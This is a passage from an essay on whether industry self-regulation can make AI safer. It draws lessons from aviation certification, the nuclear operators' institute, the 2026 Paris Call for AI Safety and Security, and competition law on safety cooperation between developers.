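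The programme still spread to dozens of countries, partly because national industries copied their neighbours. Its spread was therefore no sign that it worked, and the number of signatures on an AI pledge is equally weak evidence that the pledge works.

### Aircraft makers and their regulators

Aviation is competitive, with thin profit margins and a very good safety record, so it is a fair place to look for a race to the bottom. Will Hunt interviewed people in the industry about automation for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report from the University of California, Berkeley. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and some signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI to predict when parts would need repair and to plan routes, where a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. They were reluctant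 to let it fly the aircraft before regulators had set standards.

Aviation regulators enforce much of the safety that customers would have to demand for themselves in AI. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it, so cutting corners doesn't get a plane to market sooner unless the regulator misses it. Countries also accept one another's certificates, which Hunt considered essential. If a government let its standards slip, other regulators might refuse its certificates, and its manufacturers would then lose their export sales, so foreign competition pushes standards up. AI models don't yet have a certificate that other countries could recognise.

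Hunt also described a custom in aviation against advertising one plane as safer than another. Airbus withdrew an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's after airlines objected strongly. Crashes, and even talk of crashes, frighten passengers away from every airline. Aircraft makers have become very careful with little pressure from customers choosing the safer plane.

Boeing's 737 MAX is evidence against the more optimistic part of this account. Boeing rushed the plane's development to compete with a new Airbus, and the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. After the crashes, European officials insisted on their own review before they let the MAX fly again. Countries accept each other's safety certifications only as long as they trust each other's inspectors.

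Hunt expected firms that invested early in testing automated systems to gain an advantage later, because they could move into more critical uses as soon as the rules allowed. This advantage is one of the few that can survive copying, because rivals that adopt the same tests will still have fewer years of results to show a regulator.

### The reactor operators' institute

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and rate each plant about every two years.

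*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why the utilities accepted this. Another accident anywhere might have led the government to close every reactor, so one careless utility endangered the whole industry, an extreme case of reputation spillover. The institute reveals its ratings only to the chief executives, at a private meeting where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

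The federal regulator can threaten companies in a way the institute cannot. In 1987 it shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The institute had warned the company for years. Early in 1988 the institute sent it a harsh report on its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Members of Responsible Care faced no comparable threat.

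AI developers could copy the institute's inspections more easily than the conditions that made them work. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they had little reason to fear losing customers to an inspector's company or to a cheaper foreign supplier. Because the ratings are secret, a well-run plant also earns no public reputation from them. The institute rewards care through lower insurance premiums and the respect of other executives. An AI equivalent might make the whole industry safer without giving its most careful member anything to advertise.

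### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of a joint pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The call was still open to new signatories, which probably explains most of the difference.

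The absentees matter more. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. No Chinese developer is on either list. Partial copying of this kind hurts a leader most, although this pledge places little burden on its signatories.

Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already allows some outside testing can therefore sign without allowing more.

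Stanciuc notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The record of the Seoul and White House promises supports his view.

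One part of the call could help a careful firm. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of them, though the call sets no date for this. Buyers could then compare developers without relying on each one's choice of tests, and could see which developers had published nothing.

### Competition law

Developers asked to coordinate on safety often reply that competition law might forbid it. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Also in 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the firms would probably win.

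The antitrust risk depends on what the firms agree to do. Telling one another about accidents, or testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial, leaves each firm free to sell what it likes, though it could reveal commercial secrets. An agreement to pause development carries much more risk because it restricts output, as a cartel does, so Amodei's plan includes an antitrust waiver.

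Regulators have reasons to be careful with antitrust waivers. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, including the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. They had agreed not to compete to clean the exhaust better than the law required. BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million in fines between them, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

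That agreement removed any reward for being the cleanest carmaker, because none of the three would try. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on which tests are sufficient. A waiver could prevent this by letting them agree on a minimum while forbidding any agreement not to exceed it.
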